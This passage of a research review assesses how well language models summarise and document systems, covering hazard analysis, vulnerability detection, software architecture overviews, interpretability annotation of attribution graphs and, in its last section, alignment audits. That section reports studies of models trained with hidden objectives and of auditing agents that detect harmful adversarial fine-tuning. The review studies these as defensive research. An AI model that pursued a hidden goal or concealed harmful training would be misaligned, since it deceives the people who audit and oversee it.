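Tetteh and colleagues then applied STPA to their own tool, treating the model, the checking programs and the engineer as controllers. The hazards included unlogged calls, results attributed to the wrong model version, reports sent with unresolved errors, and analysis steered by a system description that someone had tampered with. They derived eight rules from these hazards, such as recording every call and the model version.

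The rules were tested by having models analyse the tool and searching their output for each rule. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all eight rules, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini covered three. These counts are a rough guide at best, because the search only matched keywords and the GPT models covered six rules when the prompt contained none. The rules themselves are sensible for anyone who has a model write a system overview.

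### How a model's draft affects the expert

Most of these studies rely on an expert to correct the model's draft. Siddique argues that the draft can make the expert miss more hazards. An engineer who starts from a model's list tends to think in its categories, spend time checking its entries and doubt any hazard it lacks. Siddique estimates that 60 to 70% of the effort goes into checking.

In Siddique's theory, these effects multiply. If each of the three left 80% of the engineer's ability to find missing hazards, 51% would remain (0.8³). The theory's numbers are estimates that Siddique did not test on safety engineers. A field experiment with 758 consultants offers some support, since AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

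One remedy is for the engineer to finish an analysis before asking the model what is missing. Another is for the two to work separately and someone to combine their results. The radiotherapy study roughly followed the first approach, since the models added to an existing expert analysis.

### Known faults in program code

Program code allows a more objective test because developers have documented and fixed many faults. *DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026) collected 100 security flaws from public Python projects. For each flaw, a model had to identify the original function as vulnerable and the corrected version as safe. Tossing a coin for each version would get both right 25% of the time.

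The DREA system splits the work between two models. The planner starts with a particular suspected flaw and sends queries about the rest of the project. A small explorer model searches the files and returns condensed findings. The planner then sends more queries or makes a decision.

| Planner | Both versions right, function only | Both versions right, DREA | Flaws detected by DREA | Detected for the right reason | Corrected versions wrongly flagged by DREA |
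|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19% | 42% | 80% | 36% | 45% |
| GLM-4.7 | 26% | 34% | 59% | 32% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 30% | 53% | 36% | 28% |

Without access to the rest of the project, the models did no better than chance. In one case, a function checked whether a user had permission to publish, but not whether the user could publish that particular draft, and the default setting gave everyone the general permission. "Checks permission before publishing" would be a faithful summary, but it would omit the flaw. DREA found the flaw by reading the default setting and comparing the function with similar ones that did check the draft.

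DREA did best on flaws with a visible data path. In cross-site scripting, for example, an attacker's text passes through the program onto a web page, where it can run as code. A model can follow that text step by step. With DeepSeek as planner, DREA got both versions right for 69% of cross-site scripting flaws and 71% of code injections, in which a program runs code from outside.

Other flaws are omissions, such as a missing check on who may open a file. There is no path to follow, so finding the flaw requires knowing that a check should exist. The three planners got both versions right for only 0 to 20% of access control flaws and 14 to 29% of input validation flaws. Some of these groups contain only a few flaws, but the pattern is consistent with the difficulty LLM judges have in detecting omissions. For a plant overview, it suggests that a model would more easily trace a leak from one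 tank to another than detect that a valve between them is missing.

Many correct detections had the wrong explanation. An LLM judge compared each explanation with the documented flaw, and two security researchers agreed with 94% and 96% of its verdicts in a sample of 50. An explanation that identified a real flaw other than the documented one counted as wrong. With DeepSeek as planner, DREA detected 80 flaws but explained only 36 correctly. Models often gave poor input validation as the cause, whatever the actual flaw was.

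Sun and Meng conclude that the main limit is the models' reasoning about security, not their access to information. DREA used 37% more tokens on average when DeepSeek missed a flaw than when it detected one, with about the same number of searches. Wrong explanations were also common both with and without access to the whole project.

This evidence is only partly convincing. Access clearly mattered, since it more than doubled DeepSeek's score for getting both versions right. Difficult flaws may require more reading, and a high token count doesn't show that the planner received the decisive fact. A better test would give the planner every relevant fact directly. When HiddenBench did this for group decisions, the models solved most of the tasks, so access may matter more than Sun and Meng suggest.

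Condensed findings may also have helped the planner. DeepSeek got both versions right for 42% of flaws when it received the explorer's findings and processed 88,000 tokens, compared with 24% when it searched the project itself and processed about 442,000. Sun and Meng note that the explorer was a different model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of condensing. The explorer also knew what the planner was looking for, unlike a model that writes a general overview in advance.

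### Full documents against summaries

No study reported here compared the number of hazards a model found from full component documents with the number it found from summaries of the same system. Tetteh and colleagues came closest by describing their tool in 66, 227 and 490 words. From these descriptions, the models produced 60, 48 and 80 unsafe control actions and covered four, three and eight of the rules, respectively. The longest description did best, but it also led to the most text for the keyword search to match, and no expert checked whether the hazards were real.

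A suitable experiment could work like this:

1. Choose about ten systems with unpublished documents that fit into the model's context window. Have experts list the hazards and the facts that each one depends on.
2. For some hazards, make a safe version of the system by changing one fact. In the online shop, for example, service B could recognize duplicate requests.
3. Have a model write an overview of each version by hierarchical merging, and record which of the relevant facts it contains.
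4. In separate runs, give the same model the full documents, the overview, or the overview with access to the documents. Use the same instructions and the same limit on the number of hazards, and repeat each run several times.
5. Have experts who don't know which input the model received count the hazards that it found, missed and wrongly added. Count interaction hazards separately.

When the model finds a hazard in the documents but misses it in the overview, the third step helps explain why. If the overview lacks a necessary fact, summarizing probably caused the miss. If the overview contains all the necessary facts, the model failed to connect them. The safe versions show whether the model recognizes the hazard or gives the same warning about every similar system.

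The experiment would not have to be very large. If the model finds 30% of hazards only from the documents and 10% only from the overview, about 80 hazards would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Hazards in the same system are not fully independent, so somewhat more hazards would be safer.

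## Software architecture overviews judged by developers and by rebuilding

An architecture overview explains how the parts of a program fit together, so that a new developer can start work without reading all the code. It has to name the components, describe what each does, show which depend on each other, and give the reasons for the main design decisions. Developers can check the overview by comparing it with the code or by trying to rebuild the program from the overview alone. Rebuilding would be impractical as a test for a physical system such as a water-treatment plant.

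De Luca, Santilli and colleagues (2026), in *CIAO*, asked a researcher and two software architects what such a document needs, and combined their answers with published standards. The result has eight sections:

1. The system's purpose and scope
2. Its context, meaning its users and the outside systems and data it relies on
3. The applications and databases that must be running
4. The components inside them and how these relate
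5. The files and folders that implement each component
6. Concerns that affect many components, such as security and logging
7. Qualities such as speed or ease of maintenance, with the reasons for design decisions
8. Deployment, meaning the machines and settings the software runs on

The reasons behind a design are probably the hardest part to recover, because code shows what a program does but rarely why. CIAO has the model infer these reasons from visible design choices, but first deletes all comments from the code, where programmers often explain their decisions.

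### Deriving the overview

CIAO makes a separate single pass over the code for each section:

1. A program joins the source files into one text, along with the folder structure and the important configuration files.
2. For each of the eight sections, CIAO writes a prompt containing general rules (such as not inventing components), the purpose of the section, and the whole text.
3. GPT-5 writes all eight sections in parallel.
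4. CIAO joins the sections and converts the diagrams, which GPT-5 writes as code, into images.

GPT-5 writes the document from the code, without intermediate summaries. But it writes each section without seeing the others, so the sections can contradict each other.

*CodeWiki* (Hoang, Le-Anh and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of hierarchical merging that follows the program's structure. The system first maps which parts of the code depend on each other and divides the code into a tree of modules. An agent with access to the code writes a document for each of the lowest modules, and can pass parts of a large module to further agents. A model then writes the overview of each higher module from the documents below it and the dependency map. The map shows the model which modules are connected, even if their documents don't mention it, but it wouldn't preserve a detail such as the 2-second limit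 in the payment example.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation*, started from documentation scattered across 51 GitHub projects. They split documents, interface definitions and configuration files into passages, then searched these separately for each kind of information, such as functions or constraints. GPT-5.4 then wrote a specification in which every requirement had to cite a passage. Claude Opus 4.8 checked it for gaps and unsupported claims, and three people reviewed the 340 issues it flagged. At least two of the reviewers each accepted about three quarters of the issues in full, so the check was worthwhile. The models being tested then had to draw the architecture from the corrected specification.

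### Developers reviewing their own systems

In April 2026, De Luca and colleagues had 22 developers each supply a program they had worked on and review the document CIAO generated for it. The programs ranged from 81 to 238,951 lines of code. The table shows how many developers agreed with each statement.

| Statement about the document | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gives valuable insights into the architecture | 15 | 5 | 2 |
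| It is useful for understanding and maintaining the system | 17 | 4 | 1 |
| I would consider using it in my own project | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| It is clear, well structured and easy to follow | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| It contains too much redundancy | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Its explanations are detailed enough | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| It matches the system's architecture | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| It is complete | 14 | 4 | 4 |

De Luca and colleagues conclude that developers found the documents valuable, comprehensible and broadly accurate. That conclusion is fair, but only 11 of the 22 developers said they would use the document as a reliable reference, fewer than the number who said it matched the architecture.

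Developers rated the parts closest to the code as the most accurate, and nineteen agreed that the section on components was accurate. Among the written sections, the system overview and the context section were rated lowest. Four developers disagreed that the overview was accurate, and three disagreed that the context section was. Both sections depend on facts about users and outside systems that the code may not contain.

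Developers praised and criticized the diagrams more than any other part (13 and 32 mentions, respectively). One class diagram broke off before showing all the classes, and one deployment diagram had arrows between parts that weren't connected. Developers also mentioned problems with the deployment section 14 times, missing information 8 times and inconsistencies 6 times. Generating a document took three minutes and cost $1.19 on average, so the main expense would be the developer's time to correct it.

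These reviewers knew their systems well, so they were much better placed to notice omissions than an outsider with only the document. But they were contacts of De Luca and colleagues, and 20 of the 22 were researchers or doctoral students. They also read the document before judging whether it was complete. If they had first listed the most important facts about their system, De Luca and colleagues could have counted how many were missing from the document.

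### Comparing diagrams with a reference

In *LLM-based Automated Architecture View Generation*, Sathvika, Dhar and Vaidhyanathan (March 2026) used existing diagrams as the standard. An architecture view is a diagram of one aspect of a system, such as how data moves through it. They collected 340 open-source projects with such diagrams and tried to recreate each one in 13 ways, which produced 4,137 views.

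Gemini 2.0 Flash summarized the code in pieces and then summarized the summaries. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek V2.5 drew the diagram from the combined summary, with no examples, one example or ten. The other four configurations were Claude Code, a general coding agent, and the researchers' system, ArchView, which was run with each of the three models. An LLM judge compared every view with the existing diagram. Two people also rated views of 22 projects without knowing which method had produced each view. For each configuration that people rated, the table shows the percentage of views that failed to meet expectations.

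| Method | Clarity (judge) | Completeness (judge) | Consistency (judge) | Accuracy (people) | Level of detail (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no example | 40% | 83% | 84% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V2.5, one example | 31% | 79% | 78% | 41% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ten examples | 31% | 74% | 82% | 55% | 40% |
| Claude Code | 72% | 83% | 90% | 91% | 82% |
| ArchView with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23% | 85% | 73% | 41% | 14% |

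Sathvika and colleagues report that 78% of ArchView's diagrams succeeded on clarity, but they count the 75% that only partially met expectations as successes. Only 2.5% fully met expectations for clarity, and none did for completeness. ArchView's prompts specified the granularity and drawing style, which probably helped it choose the right level of detail.

The judge rated diagrams made with ten examples as clearer and more complete than those made with one, but people rated them less accurate and their level of detail less suitable. The two methods also used different models, so the examples may not be the reason. Sathvika and colleagues report an 18-point gap between automatic and human assessment for ArchView. That figure appears to be the people's failure rate for accuracy minus the judge's failure rate for clarity, which measure different things, since a diagram can be clear but wrong.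 Their more useful finding is that the judge was too strict in about 26% of cases, often rejecting a valid simplification.

A typical mistake was drawing the code instead of the architecture. Claude Code, for example, included far too many small components. Image similarity scores barely reflected this. Claude Code scored 0.55 and ArchView 0.60, although people considered none of Claude Code's diagrams fully accurate. Sathvika and colleagues blame the summaries of the code for many of the failures. This is plausible, but the main experiment used the same summarizer throughout, so it can't show how much better the diagrams would have been without that step.

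Li and colleagues evaluated connections separately from components and used newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They added 17 course projects to the 51 from GitHub. The diagrams included 67 to 85% of the reference components, depending on the model and the agent framework. For connections, the F1 score, which penalizes both missing and extra ones, never exceeded 0.18 out of 1. Some of the missing connections could not be derived from the specification, which gave no basis for 28% of the 233 that the researchers checked. But the overall score was still about 0.11 when they counted only connections that followed directly from the specification.

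Extra connections were the most common structural error, at about 28 per diagram, while the reference diagrams averaged only 12 connections. Li and colleagues counted any connection missing from the reference diagram as extra, so some of these may exist in the software. Still, an overview with the right components but the wrong connections would be a poor basis for finding interaction hazards.

Reference diagrams can also be out of date. Sathvika and colleagues cite an analysis of 15,000 architecture views and report that developers had never updated 75% of them. A model that correctly describes the current code could therefore score lower because its description differs from an old diagram.

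### Checklists and questions about the documentation

Hoang and colleagues turned the official documentation of seven open-source projects into checklists, and had three LLM judges check whether a generated document covered each item. With Claude Sonnet 4, CodeWiki covered 375 of 486 items (a weighted score of 68.8%), while DeepWiki, a commercial system, covered 360 (64.1%). CodeWiki did better on five projects but worse on the two written mainly in C and C++. It covered 48 of 92 items for Electron, one of those two.

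These checklists can reveal omissions, but models wrote them too, and people have not thoroughly checked them. They also can't include anything the official documentation leaves out, and a judge that looks only for coverage could give credit for a false description.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development*, instead tested whether a model could use the documentation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to determine whether a program had a certain function, find the files that implemented it, and fill in missing technical details. The models received only the documentation passages most relevant to each question.

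Without documentation, the models filled in 18% of the details exactly. With the best documentation, which came from RepoAgent, a system that describes every function and class, they filled in 28%. DeepWiki's overviews of whole modules did worst on all three tasks, partly because the questions came from individual changes to the code and often concerned details that an overview is supposed to omit.

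A rating can be misleading. On one question, an LLM judge gave two documents 5 out of 5, but a model filled in all four missing details when given the first document and none when given the second. The second document was generic, and the judge had too little information about the program to detect the omissions.

Better documentation also seemed to help with real work. An agent fixed 25 of 57 software issues (43.9%) without generated documentation and 30 (52.6%) with RepoAgent's, though the difference could be due to chance. Gloaguen (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, found no general improvement when coding agents received files describing the project, while costs rose by over 20%. The agents followed the instructions in these files, but the project overviews did not help them.

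The two results are compatible if agents benefit from passages about the problem at hand but not from a general overview. An agent can also read the code itself, so it depends less on the overview, which may be why false statements harm it more than gaps do. According to *Reversa* (2026), Macke and Doyle found that incorrect documentation can harm a model's understanding of code, while missing documentation does not necessarily do so. A shift manager who can't easily inspect the plant can't easily fill gaps in an overview this way.

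### Rebuilding software from its documents

In October 2026, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, in *The Code of Theseus*, had an agent rebuild programs from generated documents. For each program, a model wrote three documents covering what the people behind the software wanted, the requirements, and the architecture. The model received some project files, such as the README, and a map of the dependencies between parts of the code, but not the source code itself. For one program, the map took 56,000 tokens, compared with 653,000 for the code.

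Three open-weight models did this for 1,000 programs, and GPT-6 Luna rated the results from 1 to 5.

| Model | Length of the architecture document | Correctness | Completeness | Clarity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 786 words | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 1,739 words | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1,868 words | 2.1 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 2.8 |

Documents more than twice as long were hardly more complete, and they scored lower on correctness. All three models did badly on requirements for qualities such as speed and security, which are rarely visible in a map of dependencies.

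Sas and colleagues also checked whether the three documents about a program fit together, since the model had written each one separately. GPT-6 Luna could link 63 to 72% of the stated wishes and 78 to 87% of the architectural elements to at least one requirement. The figures were only 5% and 10% with the requirements of another program chosen at random, so the documents clearly describe the same system. But the same model wrote all three from the same input, so they could easily share a mistake and still fit together.

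The rebuilding test covered 29 Python libraries, mostly with up to about 8,000 lines of code. It worked like this:

1. Delete the code and give a coding agent a list of the modules, classes and functions that the library's tests need.
2. Let the agent see and run 30% of the tests.
3. In one version, add only the document about what people wanted. In the other, add the requirements and architecture too.
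4. Have the agent write the library in at most 1,000 steps.
5. Run the other 70% of the tests, and compare the library's modules with the original ones.

The agent, which used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, passed 33.7% of the hidden tests with the short description and 35.8% with all three documents. The difference could be due to chance (95% interval −1.6 to 5.8 points). The structure did improve, as the F1 score for modules that the list hadn't named rose from 0.54 to 0.63, mainly because the agent recreated 63% of the original modules instead of 51%. The gain was significant with both Gemma's short documents (0.08) and Qwen's longer ones (0.12), and the difference between the two gains could be due to chance.

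The pass rate of about a third doesn't measure how much the documents preserved, because many failures probably reflect the agent's ability or the step limit. The agent failed about half of the tests that it could see and run, and 69% of the runs used all 1,000 steps. Sas and colleagues also did not include a version with no documents or one with the library's original documentation, so we don't know how much the short description contributed or how well the agent could have done with good documentation.

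*Remember Your Trace* (2026) applies a similar test to 20 Python projects. Models write code from the documentation, and unit tests check the result. Like Sas and colleagues, the paper also uses an LLM judge.

### Why omissions matter more when rebuilding

Rebuilding software from an overview can reveal gaps that someone rating the overview might not notice, because the programmer has to make a decision at every gap. For example, "Service A tries again if it gets no reply" is a clear sentence, but a programmer can't implement it without choosing how long service A should wait. If the choice is wrong and a test covers it, the test fails, even if nobody thought to check the overview for the waiting time.

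Rebuilding software from an overview is a severe test of the overview, and in one respect too severe. A one-page document can't include everything needed to rebuild thousands of lines of code and still be an overview. A 2-second wait might matter to a shift manager and the format of a log file might not, but omitting either can lower the test score equally.

Rebuilding also fails to reveal some omissions. The agent may fill in a missing fact by guessing from general knowledge, recalling the original library from its training, or reading the visible tests. Tests may not cover heavy load, rare failures or security. An overview can leave out the reasons for a decision without changing how the rebuilt program behaves, but the next developer may need those reasons to avoid undoing a safety measure. A different module structure can be as good as the original, so a low structural score doesn't prove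 that the documents were wrong.

Suppose an overview of the online shop omits the fact that service B does not recognize duplicate requests. The shop's developer might notice, but might also rate the overview highly because everything in it is true. Comparing it with a reference diagram would not reveal the omission, since both diagrams have an arrow from service A to service B. An agent rebuilding the shop might add a duplicate check by default and pass every test, because the new shop would be safer than the old one. Someone would discover the omission only by sending the same payment request twice to both versions and seeing that the original charged the card twice.

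## Assembling interpretability notes and audit findings about AI models

Developers can check an overview of a program by reading its code, but nobody can check an overview of a language model that way. Its builders can record every number it calculates, but the numbers have no names or comments. Researchers who want to know how a model reaches an answer must first write the component documents, one short note for each active part, and then condense hundreds of notes into an account of the computation. Unlike the operator of a water-treatment plant, they can switch off any part, or turn it up, and run the model again without endangering anyone.

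### Features, attribution graphs and supernodes

A good model completes the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", even though the prompt doesn't mention Texas. The model might work out the state first and then its capital, or it might simply have learned that Dallas and Austin go together.

A feature is a pattern of activity inside the model that responds to something fairly specific, such as mentions of Texas. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually train a separate network, such as a transcoder, that represents the activity as a larger set of features, with only a few active at a time.

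A feature description is a note of a few words, based mainly on the passages that activate the feature most. The descriptions for the Dallas prompt include "Texas (state)", "say capital city" and "capital (economics)". The "say capital city" feature is active on words like "in" or "the" just before the name of a capital. The "capital (economics)" feature responds to the word "capital" in texts about loans and markets. Its description is correct, but the feature presumably has little to do with the answer.

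An attribution graph shows which parts of a model contributed to one particular output. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features and the most likely next words, and its links show the estimated contribution of each node to later ones. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) counted 1,182 features in the Dallas graph of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, after removing the least influential ones.

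People make such a graph readable by grouping features with related roles into supernodes, such as one for Texas and one for "say a capital". A public human-annotated version of the Dallas graph keeps only 21 features, in five supernodes. Fully annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours.

### Grouping features by their descriptions

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, looked for the simplest way to automate this. GPT-5 mini does every step, on graphs from Gemma-2-2B:

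1. Describe each feature from five passages that strongly activate it and the output words it makes more or less likely.
2. Read the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, along with the prompt and Gemma's three likeliest next words, and sort them into named groups.
3. Read the remaining descriptions in batches of 50. Assign each feature to an existing group, leave it ungrouped or, rarely, start a new group.
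4. Review the result, dropping irrelevant groups, merging equivalent ones and moving misplaced features.

This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585. The third step resembles incremental updating, except that the most influential features come first and largely determine the groups. A role that only weak features play will therefore rarely get its own group.

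Patel and colleagues compared their groups with those in 15 human-annotated graphs. A model wrote a description of each group from the descriptions of the group's features. A model then had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group, and the five passages out of ten that activate the group.

| Groups | Features grouped per graph | Right feature picked | Right passages picked |
|---|---|---|---|
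| Human | 34 | 67% | 82% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 27 | 81% | 82% |
| Automatic, top 100 features | 49 | 83% | 82% |
| Automatic, all features | 208 | 93% | 83% |
| Random | | 22% | 55% |

The passages support the conclusion that automatic groups are as interpretable as human ones. The first test probably favours the automatic groups, because it uses the same descriptions that GPT-5 mini had sorted, while people could also consider where a feature was active and what it was connected to when forming their groups. The wrong options also came from ungrouped features. People left most of each graph ungrouped, no doubt including many features that would have fitted one of their groups, which makes the right option harder to pick for the human groups.

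The more interesting test used 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half with a US state as the unstated intermediate step and half with a country. The pipeline produced a group for the right state or country in 97 of them. In two others, the graph contained suitable features but GPT-5 mini didn't group them. In the last, no suitable feature remained after less influential ones were removed.

On its own, 97 out of 100 would be weak evidence that Gemma uses the intermediate step, because GPT-5 mini could have relied on its own knowledge that Dallas is in Texas and on its instructions, which used US states as examples. To test for an effect that GPT-5 mini's knowledge couldn't explain, Patel and colleagues changed the activity of these groups while Gemma answered. Setting the activity to zero made the correct answer less likely and doubling it made that answer more likely, both on prompts that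 Gemma had got right and on those it had got wrong.

The pipeline was also tried as a filter. It annotated 1,000 graphs for unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, GPT-5.4 rated how interesting the graphs were, and people reviewed ten, of which two seemed worth presenting. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the sentence didn't mention water, and Gemma's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River", so Gemma may have been planning ahead. Since people reviewed only ten graphs, nobody knows how many interesting ones the filter missed.

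### Labels that are too coarse for arithmetic

Earlier research found that language models add numbers along two parallel paths. One computes the last digit exactly, and the other estimates the size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 additions to see whether these paths would appear in the groups.

A judge model classified only 12 of the 1,885 group names as describing a mechanism. About two thirds named surface features, such as "digit 1" or "plus sign", and most others named the output of a number. For 60 + 90 and 114 + 405, the groups included "year digits" and "plus as 'at least'", but none about carrying or estimating.

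These groups still did well on the automatic tests, in which a model picked the right feature 87% of the time and the right passages 70% of the time. Patel and colleagues conclude that the tests measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything about the computation. Similarly, an overview of the plant could correctly sort every part into "pipes", "pumps" and "valves" without telling the shift manager how the plant cleans water.

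Gemma might also add numbers differently from the models in the earlier research, in which case it would be correct for some of the expected groups to be missing. A more basic limitation is that the pipeline groups features by their descriptions alone. It ignores the layer and word at which each feature is active, as well as all the links between features in the graph. Two features described as "Texas" can end up in the same group even if one makes "Austin" more likely and the other makes it less likely.

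Some parts of a model are hard to describe. When Patel and colleagues applied the same steps to Gemma's individual neurons, GPT-5 mini grouped only 22% of them, compared with 60% of the transcoder features. For a prompt about Burlington, only the feature version had a group for Vermont.

### Grouping features by their effects

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure what each component does in the prompt under study instead of relying on passages from elsewhere. They study single neurons, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers. In later layers the cause can be much further back, so someone reading only the highlighted word and its surroundings may miss it.

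For every neuron, the method calculates two lists of numbers. If m is the neuron's activity, xᵢ the numbers that represent word i of the prompt, and yⱼ the model's score for a possible next word j, then

input effect of word i = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

output effect on next word j = m · ∂yⱼ/∂m.

The derivatives (∂) measure how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly. The input effects show which words activated the neuron, and the output effects show which answers the neuron made more or less likely.

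To decide whether two neurons belong together, the method compares their input effects, giving a similarity a, and their output effects, giving a similarity c. It sets negative values to zero and combines the two as

s = 2ac / (a + c).

Two neurons that respond to the same words (a = 0.9) but affect the answer differently (c = 0.1) get a score of 0.18, whereas averaging a and c would give 0.5. The low score keeps neurons that promote an answer apart from those that suppress it. Among pairs of neurons in the same group, at most 0.1% had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10 to 23% for standard grouping methods.

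Language models then write one label for each group's inputs and another for its outputs, and other model calls try to predict the measured effects from these labels. On eight groups from the Dallas circuit, predictions from the model's labels had a correlation of 0.77 with the true input effects, compared with 0.78 for predictions from an expert's labels. For output effects, the correlations were 0.81 for the model and 0.65 for the expert. The comparison favored the model because it used the best of the model's 20 candidate labels.

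Arora and colleagues checked the labels by switching groups off. Llama normally answered the Dallas prompt with "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%.

| Group switched off | Result |
|---|---|
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" falls to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
| "capital city first token" | "Texas" becomes the top answer, at 93.4% |
| "not [southern capitals]" | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

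These changes fit the labels well. Without the group that turns a state into its capital, Llama gives the name of the state. But switching off any one of most of the other groups had little effect on the top answers. Those groups may be unimportant, or other groups may do the same work when one is missing. Switching off one group at a time can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Replacing one state with another

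Birardi and Paulo's probe prompting method first checks each feature on a few related prompts, then labels it using fixed rules. One feature was active on "is" in the Dallas prompt, so it looked like a feature for "is". Across five other prompts it was active on "is", "the" and "as", and its strongest activity came just before "capital", so the rules label it "Say (capital)". A researcher who disagrees with a label can look up which rule produced it.

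To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo try to replace one answer with another. For a prompt about the state containing Fort Wayne, they suppress the features for Indiana and its capital and amplify the ones for Minnesota and its capital. If the labels are right, Gemma should answer "Saint Paul" instead of "Indianapolis", and it does. As a control, they change the same number of features in the same layers, chosen at random from outside the labelled groups. They try each swap in several ways, which brings the total to 44,596 interventions.

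| Question | Swaps | Success with labelled groups | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The labelled groups clearly contain something that the random features don't. Choosing features by their influence on the output, regardless of their labels, worked in only 1 to 7% of cases. The absolute success rates are generous, however, because a swap counted as successful if any of seven combinations of groups worked at any of the strengths tried. The random features had the same chances, so the comparison is fair, but changing all the labelled groups together would succeed less often.

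With Dallas as the target, Birardi and Paulo could also compare their automatic groups with human-made ones. The automatic groups changed the answer to "Austin" for 40 of the other 49 states, the human groups for 38, and the random features for none. The human groups changed nearly as many answers with only 21 features, compared with 458 in the automatic groups, so they are arguably the better summary for a reader.

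For three of the four kinds of question, the random features used as controls suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did, although they didn't lead Gemma to any particular new answer. Since even random features can suppress an answer, a test that only switches a group off and finds that the right answer becomes less likely is weak evidence for the group's label. In the test by Arora and colleagues, the rise of "Oklahoma", which points to the capital of a neighbouring state, is more informative than the fall of "Austin".

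### Why correct labels can add up to a wrong account

A label such as "Texas" is a claim about when a feature is active. Passing every test of that claim does not show whether the feature affects the model's answer. Birardi and Paulo cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which such labels could score similarly for trained models and for models with random weights, which have learned nothing. Readers can therefore find a label convincing even when there is no sensible computation to explain.

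Suppose every label in the Dallas graph is correct, and the features "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin" are all active. Two accounts of the computation fit. In one, Dallas activates Texas, which leads to Austin. In the other, Dallas leads directly to Austin, and Texas is active only because Dallas reminds the model of it. An overview that listed the three labels in order would suggest the first account in both cases. Interventions on the Texas features can tell them apart:

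| Intervention | Expected if the answer goes through Texas | Expected if Dallas leads directly to Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the Texas features | "Austin" becomes less likely | Little change |
| Replace them with California features | "Sacramento" | "Austin" |

The accounts differ in a connection that no feature description contains. Interaction hazards are hard to find in component documents for the same reason.

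The swaps by Birardi and Paulo don't always make this distinction, because some of the successful ones also changed the answer features. Amplifying "say Saint Paul" until Gemma outputs "Saint Paul" confirms that label, but doesn't show whether Gemma used the state to reach its answer. Only swaps that leave the answer features alone test that intermediate step. Strong amplification can also produce activations that no normal prompt would.

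Even a correct account may cover only part of the computation. In the Dallas graph, 53% of the prompt's influence on the answer flows through the automatic groups and 30% through the human ones. The graphs also treat attention, which determines which earlier words a model uses, as fixed. The finished diagram shows a complete chain from Dallas to Austin, so a reader has no reason to suspect that much of the influence takes other routes. Such diagrams would be more useful if they included the share of influence that they leave out.

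The evidence that all three methods work comes mainly from simple factual questions whose intermediate step researchers knew beforehand. Someone who wants to know why a model gave bad advice has no known intermediate step to check the explanation against.

### Combining separate audits

An alignment audit is a search for unwanted behaviour in a model, such as a hidden goal. The component documents are reports from separate investigations, and someone has to decide which findings are real.

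For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams who didn't know the objective to investigate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. People can take such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but a new copy of an AI agent can always start without knowing it.

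Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, measured how well agents could find a model's hidden goal. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its features succeeded in 13% of attempts, and it often fixated on an early hypothesis. The success rate rose to 42% when many agents investigated in parallel and an outer process combined their findings. Anthropic had used the same test while developing the agents, so both rates may be higher than they would be on an unfamiliar model.

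Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, adapted the idea to test whether a customer's extra training has made a model harmful. Ten auditors running on Claude Sonnet 4 each investigate the model and write a report with a risk score from 0 to 10. Another auditor reads the ten reports, can open the full record of each investigation or run its own checks, and gives the final score. The table shows how many harmful models the auditors detected at thresholds that allowed different numbers of false alarms.

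| Harmless models wrongly flagged | Detected by a single auditor | Detected by combining ten audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.6% | 49.4% |
| At most 1% | 20.3% | 50.7% |
| At most 5% | 40.4% | 55.8% |

The first row exaggerates the benefit. Avoiding every false alarm requires a threshold above the highest score that any harmless model received, so one careless report can ruin the single auditor's result. The gain of about 15 percentage points in the last row is more realistic. Some of the false alarms were partly justified, since training on harmless material can weaken a model's safeguards.

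In the same study, giving a single auditor a summary of the whole training set, produced by hierarchical merging, raised detection from 40.4% to 51.1% with at most 5% false alarms. Without the summary, the auditor could read the training examples only one at a time and usually stopped after a few. The summary ensured that some model had read every example, and the auditor could still open the suspicious ones.

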